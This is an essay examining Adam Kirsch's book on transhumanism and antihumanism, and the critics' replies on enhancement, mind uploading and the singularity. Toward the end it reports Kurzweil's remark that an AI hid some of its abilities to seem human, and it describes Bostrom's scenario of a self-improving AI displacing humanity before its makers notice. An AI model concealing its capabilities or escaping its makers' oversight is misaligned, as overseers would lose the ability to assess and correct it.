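# Adam Kirsch on transhumanism and the replacement of humans by AI

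## Kirsch's book and the two movements it joins

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome ageing, death, limited intelligence and other limits of human life. Some expect this to end with beings who are no longer human, either our altered descendants or artificial minds that we build. The American poet and literary critic Adam Kirsch examined these ideas in *The Revolt Against Humanity: Imagining a Future Without Us*, a book of about a hundred pages that Columbia Global Reports published in January 2023. He grouped transhumanism with a radical strain of environmental thought under the name "revolt against humanity", which he used for the view that humanity's reign on Earth will end soon and that we should welcome this.

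Kirsch came to the subject from a literary background. He is an editor at the *Wall Street Journal*'s weekend Review section and has written about a dozen books, including four poetry collections. He told the journalist Annelise Jolley, in *Welcoming the End of Our World*, that the idea came to him during the pandemic, when so much of his work moved online that he could picture a future in which people no longer live in physical bodies.

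Kirsch's book has an introduction and six chapters, according to the table of contents at Schweitzer Online, a German bookseller. The philosopher Ian James Kidd, in *The Revolt Against Humanity by Adam Kirsch*, counts the introduction as chapter one, so his chapter numbers are one too high. The first three chapters deal with the environmental thinkers, the fourth and fifth with transhumanism, and the sixth, "The Sphere of Spiritual Warfare", with what humanists can say in reply. Kirsch also adapted the book for two magazines. The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity's End* condenses the whole argument, while The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* covers the opening of the transhumanist half.

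### Two routes to a world without us

Kirsch dates transhumanism as a distinct school of thought to the 1980s. By the 1990s it had its own publications and organisations, among them the World Transhumanist Association, which renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008. In 1998 about twenty scientists and writers issued a Transhumanist Declaration, which proposed to overcome "aging, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering, and our confinement to planet Earth". Kirsch's own definition goes further than this proposal, which could be read as a programme for better human lives. He writes in The Atlantic that transhumanists believe the only way forward is to create intelligent beings "that will no longer be Homo sapiens". He counts as transhumanists both the people who hope to re-engineer their own brains and bodies and the people who await, in hope or in fear, an artificial intelligence far superior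 to ours. The first group expects to live through the change, while the second may not, and much of the dispute over Kirsch's thesis comes from this difference.

The Anthropocene is the proposed geological epoch in which human activity shapes the whole planet. "Anthropocene antihumanism" is Kirsch's own label for the view that we have ruined nature so thoroughly that our disappearance would be just, or simply good. Ordinary environmentalists do not think this. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* helped start the modern movement, wanted farmers to control insects by methods that would not destroy people as well. Kirsch's chief philosophical example of antihumanism is David Benatar, a South African who argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that people ought to stop having children. Benatar asks what is so special about a world with moral agents in it, and attributes our attachment to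 such a world to self-importance. He looks forward to the day when things will be as they should be and "there will be no people". But his main argument is that the pain in human lives outweighs the pleasure. As Mark O'Connell pointed out in The New York Review of Books, Benatar writes less as an environmentalist than as a moral philosopher, and Kirsch enlists him because he denies that our extinction would deprive the universe of anything of value.

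The two movements disagree about technology, reason and, most deeply, consciousness. On Kirsch's account, antihumanists think the universe could be meaningful without anyone to notice, while transhumanists think it needs minds to be meaningful but that those minds need not be human. Kirsch's thesis is that the two groups nevertheless agree on something, because both imagine worlds "from which we have disappeared, and rightfully so". As he put it to Jolley, both conclude that "there's nothing essential about the existence of Homo sapiens". He also expects them to find common ground in practical politics. He can imagine people from both camps deciding that a planet of 70 million would be better than one of seven billion, since the smaller population could do everything humans need to do with less harm to the Earth.

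Conservative critics of biotechnology have discussed the resemblance between the two movements for decades. Charles Rubin pointed out in *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, his review of the book in The New Atlantis, that in 1994 he had called the robot world of the transhumanists and the wild world of the "deep ecologists" two sides of the same coin. Kirsch adds the claim that the two together amount to a new way of making sense of human existence, in the same category as Christianity or communism.

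### Why a failed prophecy might matter

That comparison allows Kirsch to set aside whether any of the forecasts will come true. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells his followers that some of them will not die before they see him coming in his kingdom. This did not happen, at least in any straightforward sense, but the promise still changed the world. Communism is his other example of a movement built on unfulfilled prophecies. Kirsch argues that large historical changes begin when people start to think differently about themselves and their destiny, and that a mistaken prediction can bring this about as well as a correct one.

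Kirsch's two examples show that a failed prophecy can matter, but not that this one will, because he has picked two of the most successful and a great many others have been forgotten. He partly concedes this when he writes that the revolt is not yet a movement on that scale "and might never be". He therefore needs evidence that the ideas are spreading, and his evidence is uneven. He cites Richard Powers's novel *The Overstory* (2018), in which some of the characters rank trees above people, as a sign that the reading public has embraced antihumanist ideas. O'Connell replies that what a novel's characters say reveals very little about what its readers believe.

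Kirsch makes a stronger case about transhumanism, where he can cite investments. The investor Peter Thiel has backed research into life extension, and the founders of Google set up a company, Calico, to study ageing. This spending was meant to lengthen human lives, so it is good evidence that rich people want to avoid death but much weaker evidence that they would welcome a successor species.

### What sort of critique this is

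Kirsch told City Journal in January 2023 that, in writing about the revolt, "I'm not arguing for it, and I'm actually not even arguing against it". He wanted to explore the ideas and the people who advance them. In a letter to readers in *The Revolt Against Humanity*, his publisher, Nicholas Lemann, presents him as an observer of these movements and "not as a champion". Reviewers have nonetheless interpreted the book very differently. An anonymous reviewer at Kirkus Reviews called it a critical assessment. David Randall (2023), in *Trans Antihumanism*, read it as a warning to humanists about a rising danger. Rubin thought that Kirsch explains the ideas fairly for most of the book and then surrenders to them in the last chapter.

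Kirsch declines to say whether the end of humanity would be good or bad, so his "critique" is the kind of examination a literary critic gives a text rather than a refutation. Throughout, he asks where an idea comes from and what need it meets in the people who hold it, most often by tracing a technical forecast back to a religious hope. He does judge particular points. He says that transhumanism has "an innate tendency to overpromise", and he finds the glee of some advocates of extinction outrageous. He admitted to Jolley that he shares the instinctive revulsion many people feel at a future cut off from the human past. But he added that his research had shown him the weakness of the argument he would once have made, that we must resist such developments to save what we value. He thinks that disliking where a technology is heading does not make people give it up.

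Kirsch's style makes these layers harder to tell apart. He often begins a passage with what transhumanists believe and then continues in their voice without marking the change, as a narrator in fiction might borrow a character's thoughts. In The Atlantic he reports their belief that we will soon begin to escape our bodies, and in the next sentence he writes, with no attribution, that "we have already made the key conceptual breakthroughs". The philosopher Nolen Gertz, writing in Commonweal in November 2023, took such sentences as Kirsch himself echoing transhumanist claims, and complained that he makes both movements look more convincing than they are by leaving out basic objections. Gertz may be wrong about what Kirsch believes, but he has a point about the effect, since readers who see a confident claim without a reply tend to assume that no reply exists.

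### Whether the two movements belong together

In *A World Beyond Us*, the philosopher David E. Cooper (2023) thinks that Kirsch exaggerates the affinity between the two movements. Antihumanists are misanthropes in the philosophical sense, meaning that they judge humanity to be morally awful. Transhumanists need not agree, and Cooper doubts that they consistently could, because if humans are as greedy and short-sighted as antihumanists say, they can't be trusted to design the next form of intelligent life. He suggests that the transhumanist verdict is closer to Kant's opinion of the peoples who lived before the Enlightenment, whom Kant thought immature rather than evil.

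Kirsch offers a partial answer in The American Scholar, where he writes that both groups see human nature as "morally and physically circumscribed". Both do, but people can be limited without being guilty. The phrase "rightfully so" doesn't distinguish between expecting an immature person to grow up and expecting a wicked one to be stopped. For antihumanists, our disappearance is right because we deserve it, while for transhumanists it is right, if it is right at all, in the way that it is right for childhood to end.

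O'Connell, who profiled leading transhumanists in *To Be a Machine* (2017), a book Kirsch cites, questions the category itself and thinks Kirsch at times stretches it almost too far. Kirsch counts among the antihumanists the "object-oriented ontologists", philosophers who deny that human beings hold a privileged rank among things. O'Connell says they want to remove a conceptual barrier and have no wish for people to disappear. Transhumanism also seems to him an awkward fit, because its adherents want to exceed human limits without opposing humanity, and few desires are more human than the desire to be more than one is.

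Kirsch asks what reason we would have to exist if an artificial intelligence could do everything better, and O'Connell still thinks transhumanists would answer that we would have none. Kirsch's pairing of the two movements is therefore strong for transhumanists who would hand the world over to machines, but weak for those who want to live to 170 in a better body, since they intend to be part of the future. Cooper notes that Kirsch largely passes over such differences, treating a future of cyborgs and a future of disembodied programs as much the same.

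### Toby Ord as a test case

Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford whom Kirsch calls a transhumanist, is the hardest figure to fit into Kirsch's account of a revolt against humanity, because he wants humanity to make reducing existential risks a priority. By existential risk he means the risk of "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". This could happen through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, or a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Ord estimates the total risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. Natural hazards such as asteroids account for almost none of it. He infers that they pose a risk below about one in 1,000 per century, because our species has survived them for some 2,000 centuries. The rest comes from human activity, through nuclear weapons and, in the near future, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence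 that does not share our goals.

Kirsch answers that transhumanists are calm about the disappearance of our species and worry only that it will happen before we have invented our successors. As far as anyone knows, no other species can reason, and if we die out "it may be game over for the mind". On this reading, Ord wants to save mind, and *Homo sapiens* matters because it is, for now, the only species known to have it. Kirsch supports this reading with two of Ord's remarks. Ord loves humanity "not because we are Homo sapiens, but because of our capacity to flourish", and he thinks that reaching our full potential would probably turn us into something "beyond the humanity of today".

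Kirsch is right that Ord attaches no ultimate importance to the human species as a biological kind, and much of what Ord has said elsewhere supports this. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast about *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, Ord explained that by humanity he means "humanity or our rightful heirs", and that artificial intelligences might qualify as heirs. He told Andy Fitch in an interview that intrinsic value does not lie in the human species alone. He thinks humans have a special role as stewards of value because they are the only creatures on Earth who can respond to moral reasons. He also expects humans to develop into something else in time.

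But "mind" is the wrong name for what Ord wants to preserve. If humans died out and another intelligent animal later evolved on Earth, mind would have survived, but Ord said on the podcast that he would not count this as the future he is talking about. Nor would he count a successor we made that had "very little value", however clever it was. Our successors have to come from us and be able to realise the best of what we could have become. Under Kirsch's summary, a brilliant but worthless machine could acceptably replace us, which Ord would class as a catastrophe.

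The word "welcome" also fits Ord poorly. Kirsch writes that transhumanists regard the end of *Homo sapiens* as a wonderful prospect, but Ord treats it as an open question. He says future generations might decide that changing would mean losing something of terrible importance, and might then go to great lengths to stay as they are. He wants the choice to wait until the present dangers have passed and people have had time for what he calls the Long Reflection, a public debate that could last for centuries. A wrong decision then would be another existential risk.

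Ord's reasons for preventing a catastrophe also go beyond a concern for mind. He says the long-term future moves him most, but he also appeals to the suffering of the people who would be alive at the time, and to a debt we owe to the generations who built the world we inherited. His diagnosis of our condition is the one Cooper ascribes to transhumanists. In *The Precipice* (2020) he writes that humanity "lacks the maturity" to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover, and in interviews he compares our species to an adolescent, strong enough to get into trouble but not yet wise enough to stay out of it.

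According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, Ord admits that when he was younger he sometimes took comfort in the thought that the destruction of humanity might not be bad at all, since people who never come into existence cannot suffer. He gave up that view, which is close to Benatar's. Kirsch defines the revolt by the beliefs that the end of humanity's reign is imminent and that we should welcome it. Ord thinks the end may be near but wants to prevent it, and he would let later generations decide whether to welcome a slower and more deliberate change.

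## Is human nature only a stage?

Transhumanists' hopes for technology rest on the claim that humans have no fixed nature, or at least none that we have to keep. In The American Scholar, Kirsch assembles the case for this claim from writers of very different periods, starting with biology. According to Genesis, God made humans in his own image, which would be a good reason to stay as we are. Darwin took that reason away, because natural selection has no goal and so did not aim at *Homo sapiens*. Kirsch quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who sees "no reason to think that Sapiens is the last station". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Kirsch presents as the leading academic transhumanist, also writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that after *The Origin of Species* it became more plausible to see present-day humanity as an early phase of evolution than as its endpoint.

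The next premise is that technology has always been part of being human. Humans are slower than horses and weaker than elephants, but they dominate both because they can make up for what their bodies lack. On this view, pacemakers did not turn us into cyborgs, or hybrids of organism and machine. Transhumanists like to cite a Renaissance precedent, Giovanni Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486), in which God tells mankind that other creatures live within fixed laws while man is the "free and proud shaper" of his own being. Kirsch's quotation ends there, but in the longer passage that Bostrom quotes, God adds that man can also descend to "the lower, brutish forms of life". Pico is a doubtful precedent for the view that no form of life has a special standing, because he ranked the forms a person might take. He also attributed a person's change of form to the soul's own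 decision and did not mention tools.

The philosopher Max More, who wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism, denies in *Hyperagency as a Core Attraction and Repellant for Transhumanism* (2013) that human nature has "any claim on our allegiance". He considers it one point on an evolutionary path, which we may reshape as we see fit. The inventor Ray Kurzweil writes that something human will remain, because ours is the species that "inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach". By that definition, leaving *Homo sapiens* behind would itself be characteristically human.

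This conclusion does not follow from the premises. If evolution had no purpose in producing us, then nobody meant human nature to last, but it might still be worth keeping, as many unplanned things are. Kurzweil's consolation is also hard to reconcile with More's claim. If humans inherently seek to pass their limits, they do have a nature, and Kurzweil evidently thinks that this part of it deserves our loyalty. The argument does show that being natural is not enough reason to keep a trait, and transhumanists need only this narrower point for most of their purposes.

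In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom gives a reason to want human nature to change. He suggests that the thoughts and feelings open to humans are presumably a tiny part of what is possible, and that biology limits us much as it limits chimpanzees, who cannot understand what it is like to be human. In a 2006 essay that Kirsch quotes, Bostrom asks readers to imagine their 170th birthday. They feel stronger than ever, have invented entirely new art forms, and listen to music that is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak".

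In Bostrom's scene, the same person is still there, celebrating birthdays. Kirsch, however, ends his essay by recalling the character in *The Overstory* who drinks poison for the sake of the trees. He writes that for transhumanists the replacement of humanity by a better species is "a similarly worthy sacrifice". More rejects this reading. He grants that "posthuman" may sound like a new species usurping the human race, but says he means a step-by-step transformation in which people decide which parts of their humanity to keep. Transhumanists also disagree about whether the result would be a different species. Sorgner reports in *On Transhumanism* that the futurist FM-2030 thought posthumans would no longer belong to our species, while Bostrom thinks they still would.

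Kirsch overstates the movement's founding document in the same way, writing that it "unequivocally endorsed an ambitious program of species transformation". *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) is more guarded, at least in the 2009 revision, whose wording matches Kirsch's quotations. It says that some possible scenarios lead to "enhanced human conditions", and that in other realistic ones we lose most or all of what we value.

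Someone who finds all of this unattractive might still think that other people should be free to try it. In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg argues for a right to modify one's own body and derives it from rights that people already accept. We think it is wrong to force corrective surgery on disabled people who want to keep the bodies they have. If the reason is that people have authority over their own bodies, then it is equally wrong to stop them from making changes that others find abnormal, such as turning their skin green. Sandberg presents this as a negative right, so other people must not interfere but have no duty to help. The right covers only changes to one's own body, so parents who edit an embryo need another justification. In reply to the philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects to the urge to master the mystery of birth, More argues that a strong immune system, or freedom from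 an inherited tendency to depression, would widen the range of lives a child could later choose.

### Missed dates and a bad precedent

Kirsch's complaint that transhumanism overpromises rests mainly on medical forecasts. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil reported taking 250 supplements a day and half a dozen intravenous therapies a week. He hoped to stay alive until treatments that reverse ageing arrived "in the second decade of this century", a target that Kirsch counts as missed. In 2009 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas wrote that he expected life-extending medical robots, small enough to repair cells from inside the bloodstream, "perhaps during the 2020s". Kirsch says only that this now looks unlikely, and the decade has three years left. The longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey suggested in 2008 that the first person to live to 1,000 had already been born, a prediction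 that no one can disprove for about another century.

Bostrom himself joked in 2014 that two decades is a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change, because it is near enough to attract attention but far enough away to allow for breakthroughs nobody can yet imagine.

In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More answers that no specific prediction is essential to the philosophy, which commits its followers to goals and a general direction but leaves the means and the schedule open. This is a fair defence of the goals, since a cure for ageing would still be a cure if it came a century late. It is a weaker defence of the hope Kirsch describes, that people alive today have a chance of becoming effectively immortal, because they will benefit only if the treatments come in time.

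Kirsch's other objection is that success might be worse than failure. He argues that we devastated the planet when technology let us reshape it to suit our desires, and that the result of reshaping our bodies and minds "might be equally dismaying". He offers this as an argument for caution and does not develop it. The comparison fits inherited changes much better than enhancements that adults choose for themselves. People who burn fuel pass most of the damage on to others, and mistakes in inherited changes would also fall on people who had no say. Adults who choose a bad enhancement suffer most of the harm themselves.

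Kirsch takes this danger seriously, even though the technologies keep failing to arrive, because the forecasters are extrapolating from real developments. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won the 2020 Nobel Prize in chemistry for CRISPR, a tool for deleting and replacing individual genes. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited with CRISPR to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists and the public around the world condemned him, and he was sentenced to three years in prison.

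### What becomes ordinary medicine

Kirsch concedes that these objections will probably not stop anyone. In 1999 the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles cited an estimate that about 10 per cent of Americans were already cyborgs in the technical sense, because they had pacemakers, artificial joints or implanted lenses. Nobody finds them sinister. Many people did find "test tube babies" sinister in 1978, when the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born, but the method has since produced some eight million people. Kirsch expects gene editing to follow the same course. He thinks that once it works reliably, refusing to remove a genetic disease from an embryo will be as rare as refusing a child a blood transfusion, and may cause as much indignation.

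Kirsch expects people to accept such technologies as long as they understand them as ways to cure disease or overcome disability. He Jiankui's experiment is a problem for this view, since protection from HIV is a medical aim and He was still condemned. IVF also met hostility at first, though, so the example may show only that acceptance takes time. But Kirsch's condition also leaves out much of what transhumanists want. Natasha Vita-More, an early theorist of the movement, imagines artists sculpting the human body and asks why prosthetics should only replace missing parts. The spread of pacemakers is weak evidence of how people would receive such changes.

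Predicting that people will get used to something also does not show that they should. The bioethicist Leon Kass quoted Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov, "man gets used to everything—the beast!", to make this point about reproductive technology in the 1990s.

### Kass and the wisdom of repugnance

Kass trained as a doctor and biochemist and later chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. Kirsch calls him one of the most eloquent opponents of transhumanist ambitions and takes from him the idea that disgust can be a kind of knowledge. Kass holds that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a deep wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. Our horror at incest, for instance, goes well beyond worry about the genetic risks of inbreeding. Kass thinks that if human cloning horrifies most people in a similar way, it violates something we rightly hold dear.

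Kirsch replies that racial mixing and homosexuality also once looked like defilement to most people, and that humanity held slavery and the caste system dear for millennia. People overcame these prejudices and institutions by subjecting them to rational scrutiny, which he says is "exactly what Kass seeks to avoid". He also doubts that cloning would injure anyone's dignity, since an identical twin is a genetic duplicate too. He suspects that Kass is really defending the value of striving, since there is no glory in being Mozart if genetic engineering can make everyone better than Mozart.

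Charles Rubin answered in The New Atlantis that Kirsch had misunderstood Kass's argument. Rubin said that Kass never claimed all repugnance is wise, and that he treats it as a spark for rational discussion, not a substitute for it. Kass's own text largely supports Rubin. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, first published in 1997 after the cloning of Dolly the sheep, Kass (1998) writes that "revulsion is not an argument". He also anticipates Kirsch's historical point, writing that people now calmly accept some of yesterday's repugnances, though not always for the better. He then argues that cloning was dangerous, since Dolly's makers transferred 277 adult nuclei to get one live lamb, that it would turn having children into a form of manufacture, and that it would give the cloners despotic power over the cloned. On twins, he answers that a clone would be the twin of its own parent, with a set of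 genes "that has already lived", so other people would always compare the child with the original.

Rubin's description is still too mild. Kass calls widespread revulsion *prima facie* evidence of a violation, and writes that the burden of moral argument "must fall entirely on those" who want to dismiss it as timidity or superstition. Kirsch's examples do count against this rule. In a society where most people found mixed marriages revolting, the rule would have put the whole burden on the couples who wanted to marry. Kass limits the wisdom of repugnance to "crucial cases", but he gives no way to recognise one except by examining the reasons. Once we have good reasons, the disgust adds little. Kirsch is therefore wrong to accuse Kass of avoiding reason, but he is right that disgust should not have the authority Kass gives it.

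In Commonweal, the Christian ethicist Gilbert Meilaender tries to defend that authority by appealing to upbringing. Following Aristotle and C. S. Lewis, he argues that reason alone cannot make us live well, and that we also need emotions trained to love what is good and feel repugnance at what is evil. This improves on Kass, because it explains why some people's disgust could be more trustworthy than others'. But the people who recoiled from mixed marriages had been brought up to do that too, so we would need another standard to tell good training from bad. Meilaender takes his from Christianity, writing that because God took on a human body in Jesus, we have no need to run from our own bodies and their limits.

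### The shape of a life

Meilaender's objection to life extension relies less on theology. He argues that a bodily life has a beginning, a middle and an end, and that this shape places us among people who came before us and people who will outlive us. He borrows an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin. A grandmother of 60, a mother of 35 and a daughter of nine differ enormously in body, mind and experience. If each were 10,000 years older, they would be 10,060, 10,035 and 10,009. The grandmother would still be 51 years older than her granddaughter, but that would be a difference of only about half a per cent, and the three women would for practical purposes be contemporaries.

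The example shows that very long lives would take away the experience of belonging to a generation, a loss distinct from boredom or overcrowding. Nobody in that family would still be the old one whom the others look after, or the young one with everything to learn. The example is a weaker argument against lives of the length Bostrom imagines. When the grandmother reaches 170, her granddaughter is 119, and the relative gap between them has narrowed but not closed. People who lived for 10,000 years might also go on having children, and then the age gap between the oldest and the youngest would be far greater than it is now. Meilaender's worry applies most to a world that has largely stopped having children, and he does think that transhumanists want to make birth unnecessary. Temkin himself expressly declines to argue for a single thesis in *Is living longer living better?* (2008), which asks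 whether we should conquer ageing if we can.

More would call Meilaender's position "limitationism", his word for the attitude that the basic limits of human life are sacred, or that our dignity and sense of meaning depend on them. More accepts limits that people set for themselves. He also denies that transhumanists loathe the body, which he says they regard as a marvellous but flawed piece of engineering, and finds the origin of that idea "hard to fathom". Meilaender quotes an evident source, the futurist Mike Treder, who called it a "loathsome and cruel trick" of nature to imprison the brain in something as weak and short-lived as the human body. More's acceptance of self-imposed limits also does not answer the point about generations, because a person who can choose when to stop living still cannot choose alone to live in a society where people grow old and make way for others.

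### Bacteria and Neanderthals

All these disputes assume that if posthumans arrive, humans will go. The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, who is sympathetic to transhumanism, thinks this is Kirsch's main mistake. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) argues that a new form of life can appear without the old one going extinct. Eukaryotes, the complex cells that make up plants and animals, evolved roughly two billion years ago. The simpler prokaryotes, which include bacteria, survived and found more places to live. Microbes that cannot use oxygen survived the rise of those that can. Mammals spread and diversified after the dinosaurs, and birds prospered beside them, often in the same ecosystems. Ćirković adds that most living transhumanists consider human extinction neither necessary nor desirable, though he cites no survey.

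This is logically correct, and it shows that a world with posthumans need not be "a world without us". Whether that is reassuring depends on how closely the newcomers would resemble us. Ćirković's survivors mostly lived differently from the forms that arose beside them; bacteria, for example, do not need what elephants need. By contrast, Neanderthals and modern humans hunted many of the same animals in the same places, and the Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of our species' spread across Europe. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, climate and the Neanderthals' small numbers each contributed, so the case does not prove that a more capable relative destroys its rivals. But enhanced humans would want the same land, work and political power as everyone else, so they would be more like a second human species than a new kind of cell.

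Unlike Neanderthals, they could also make laws. Some opponents of human genetic modification doubt that laws would hold. Bostrom quotes the bioethicist George Annas and two colleagues, who fear that posthumans would see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, or that ordinary people would attack first. He replies that transhumanists agree that either would be an atrocity but deny that genetic changes to improve health or memory are likely to lead to one.

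Humans could also disappear without any conflict. Neanderthals had children with modern humans, and most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA. The gradual transformation that More describes would be more like this than like a war, because unmodified humans would become fewer as people chose modification for themselves or their children. The coexistence that Ćirković describes would then depend on enough people declining. Sandberg's right would protect adults who declined, but Kirsch expects that hardly any parents will refuse to edit a genetic disease out of an embryo. If parents moved from curing disease to improving healthy children, unmodified humans could become a small minority.

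## Mind uploading, the singularity and the claim that minds are information

Some transhumanists want to go beyond editing genes and living to 170, and do without a body altogether by uploading their minds. Kirsch writes in The Atlantic that the source of all the limits they resent is "embodiment itself".

The plan, as Kirsch describes it, starts from the idea that the brain is a computer made of organic tissue, which we came to see by building computers out of silicon transistors. On this view, the brain generates experiences by combining neurons, much as a machine performs calculations by combining bits. A scanner would record the state of every synapse, or junction between neurons, at a given moment. Kirsch calls this record the connectome, a word neuroscientists use for the map of the brain's connections. Engineers would then load the record into a computer that emulates a brain, and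 the result would be "for all intents and purposes, a human mind". It would live in a virtual environment, where it could have adventures like those in a film or a video game.

Kurzweil argues that this copying would count as survival. He calls himself a "patternist", someone who believes that patterns of information are the fundamental reality. Kirsch gives DNA, computer chips and the letters on a page as examples. If a mind is also a pattern, it doesn't matter whether neurons or transistors carry it, and the upload is "still authentically you". The Dutch neuroscientist Randal Koene calls such minds Substrate-Independent Minds. He expects that people could embody their identities and memories in many physical forms and keep backups in case the hardware failed.

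### A working copy, a conscious copy, the same person

Kirsch's account of uploading conflates three claims. The first is that the copy would work, meaning it would talk, remember and solve problems as the original did. The second is that it would be conscious. The third is that it would be the same person, so that somebody who uploaded and then died would have survived. These claims are separate because a copy could work perfectly without feeling anything, and a conscious copy could still be a new person with your memories.

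Patternism can be true even if the copy does not work, because a mind might be a pattern that the scanner fails to capture. In 1986 biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. The diagram did not show which connections excite the next neuron and which inhibit it, so nobody could simulate the worm's nervous system from it alone. Kurzweil leaves open how much detail a copy would need. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a review of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), quotes his prediction that settling this question will be a major research project of the next two decades.

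Patternism requires that a working copy be conscious. Kurzweil thinks consciousness probably arises from the way our brains arrange information, so a digital copy could leave out a particular protein without losing anything that matters. He compares the mind to a jpeg, a picture file that looks the same on a floppy disk or a USB drive. But a jpeg is just a sequence of ones and zeros, and people disagree about whether an experience is like that. A computer that simulates a fire doesn't burn anything, but one that simulates addition really does add, and patternists assume that consciousness is like addition.

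They also need the copy to be the same person, which Koene's backups make hard to defend. Suppose the scan leaves the brain unharmed. The person goes home, while a copy with the same memories starts running in the laboratory. The two immediately begin to have different experiences, and they can't both be the one person who came in that morning. If the original dies a week later, the copy will carry on, but it is hard to see how that helps the person who died.

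Kurzweil saw this problem. In *The Singularity Is Near* he imagines someone telling him one morning that his copy is ready and his old body is no longer needed, and he says he might object. He prefers to have small artificial parts replace his brain bit by bit, so that there are never two of him. A strict patternist cannot explain why this gradual route seems less frightening, since the pattern at the end is the same whether the change took a second or ten years. If the gradual route saves the person and the sudden one doesn't, then something besides the pattern matters, presumably an unbroken physical history.

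In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that we should care about whether our memories, intentions and character continue, rather than whether the result is strictly the same person. On his view, being copied is about as good as ordinary survival. A transhumanist can defend uploading on this view, but then has to admit that it doesn't offer immortality as most people understand it.

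People who hope to live for ever by uploading need all three claims to be true, unless they follow Parfit. People who want artificial minds to inherit the Earth don't need the claim about personal identity, because a worthy successor need not be anybody who lived before. People who only fear losing out to machines have reason to worry as soon as the machines work.

### Bodies and the hard problem

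Two of Kirsch's philosophical reviewers think he accepts too much of this view. Cooper says Kirsch is "too quick to accept" that minds are information-processing systems. Cooper argues that human beings are so involved in the world that we can't imagine our thoughts, moods and feelings apart from practical, bodily engagement with it, and that thinkers who ignore this too easily attribute a mind to a disembodied program.

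A defender of uploading could reply that the copy would get a virtual body in a virtual world. This answers Cooper's objection if a mind only needs some body to act with, but not if it needs a living body that gets hungry and can die, because nothing in a simulation is at stake in that way. The objection also has more force against artificial minds that never had a body than against uploads, since an uploaded carpenter, for example, would at least remember what wood feels like.

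Nolen Gertz, in Commonweal, objects to sentences in the book such as "we know that the human mind has a completely material basis", and to a passage about "laser porting", which would send minds across the universe at the speed of light. Gertz calls this a simplistic dualism of mind and body, and points out that even Descartes denied that the mind is in the body as a sailor is in a ship. He adds that nobody has solved the "hard problem of consciousness", which is to explain how something entirely physical can be conscious.

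He is right that the hard problem remains unsolved and that Kirsch should have told his readers so. But the problem applies to brains as much as to computers, so it alone is no reason to think that only brains can be conscious. David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the problem, argued in 1995 that a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious. He imagined surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so they go on describing vivid reds and sharp pains. If their experience were fading as this happened, they would be wildly wrong about their own minds despite reasoning correctly, which Chalmers found very hard to believe. The argument works only if a chip can do everything that matters in a neuron, so it supports the claim that a working copy would be conscious but doesn't show that anyone could build one.

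### Two meanings of the singularity

Unlike uploading, which would start from a human brain, the singularity as Kirsch explains it would start with engineers building an artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn about any subject instead of one narrow field such as chess. The machine would then redesign itself to be slightly better. The improved version would be better at designing AI, so it would make a larger improvement, and so on for as long as it could get more computing power. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Bostrom thinks it reasonable to worry that humanity could lose its place as "apex cogitator over the course of an hour or two", before the machine's makers notice.

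Kurzweil also expects AI to improve itself, but he uses "singularity" to mean the merging of people with their machines, which he thinks will follow. He writes that we will build brain–computer interfaces to extend our brains with "layers of virtual neurons" in the cloud, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The difference matters for Kirsch's thesis because in Kurzweil's scenario we are part of whatever takes over, while in Bostrom's something else takes over from us. Kurzweil regards the merger as the fulfilment of humanism.

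In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass a basic version of the Turing test, in which a computer tries to be taken for a human in written conversation. He predicts the singularity for 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, though he now thinks 2029 was too cautious, since in 2024 an AI already had to hide some of its abilities to seem human.

These forecasts have fared much better than his medical ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. Later models have completed much longer tasks. The tasks are mostly software work, which a self-improving AI would need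 to do well, so the trend lends some support to the singularity in Bostrom's sense. It is much weaker evidence about Kurzweil's forecast of a merger by 2045, which also depends on devices that can connect to a living brain in enormous detail.

### Einstein for a day

Kurzweil claims that electronic circuits are more than a million times faster than the electrochemical switching in mammalian brains. If so, according to a calculation by Kirsch that The New York Review of Books quotes, an AI exactly as intelligent as Albert Einstein could do a million days of thinking (about 2,739 years) in one day.

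The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if thinking speeds up as much as switching does. A brain makes up for its slow neurons by running billions of them at once, and a computer has to carry out many operations to imitate one neuron. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses a typical estimate that emulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Kirsch mentions that Fugaku, the most powerful supercomputer of 2020, could perform about 10¹⁷. On those figures, Fugaku would have needed roughly ten seconds to emulate one second of Einstein's thinking, even though its circuits were far more than a million times faster than his neurons. Reaching the millionfold speedup Kirsch describes would take about 10²⁴ operations a second. An AI that did not imitate neurons might need far fewer, but comparing its switching speed with that of neurons would not show how fast it thinks.

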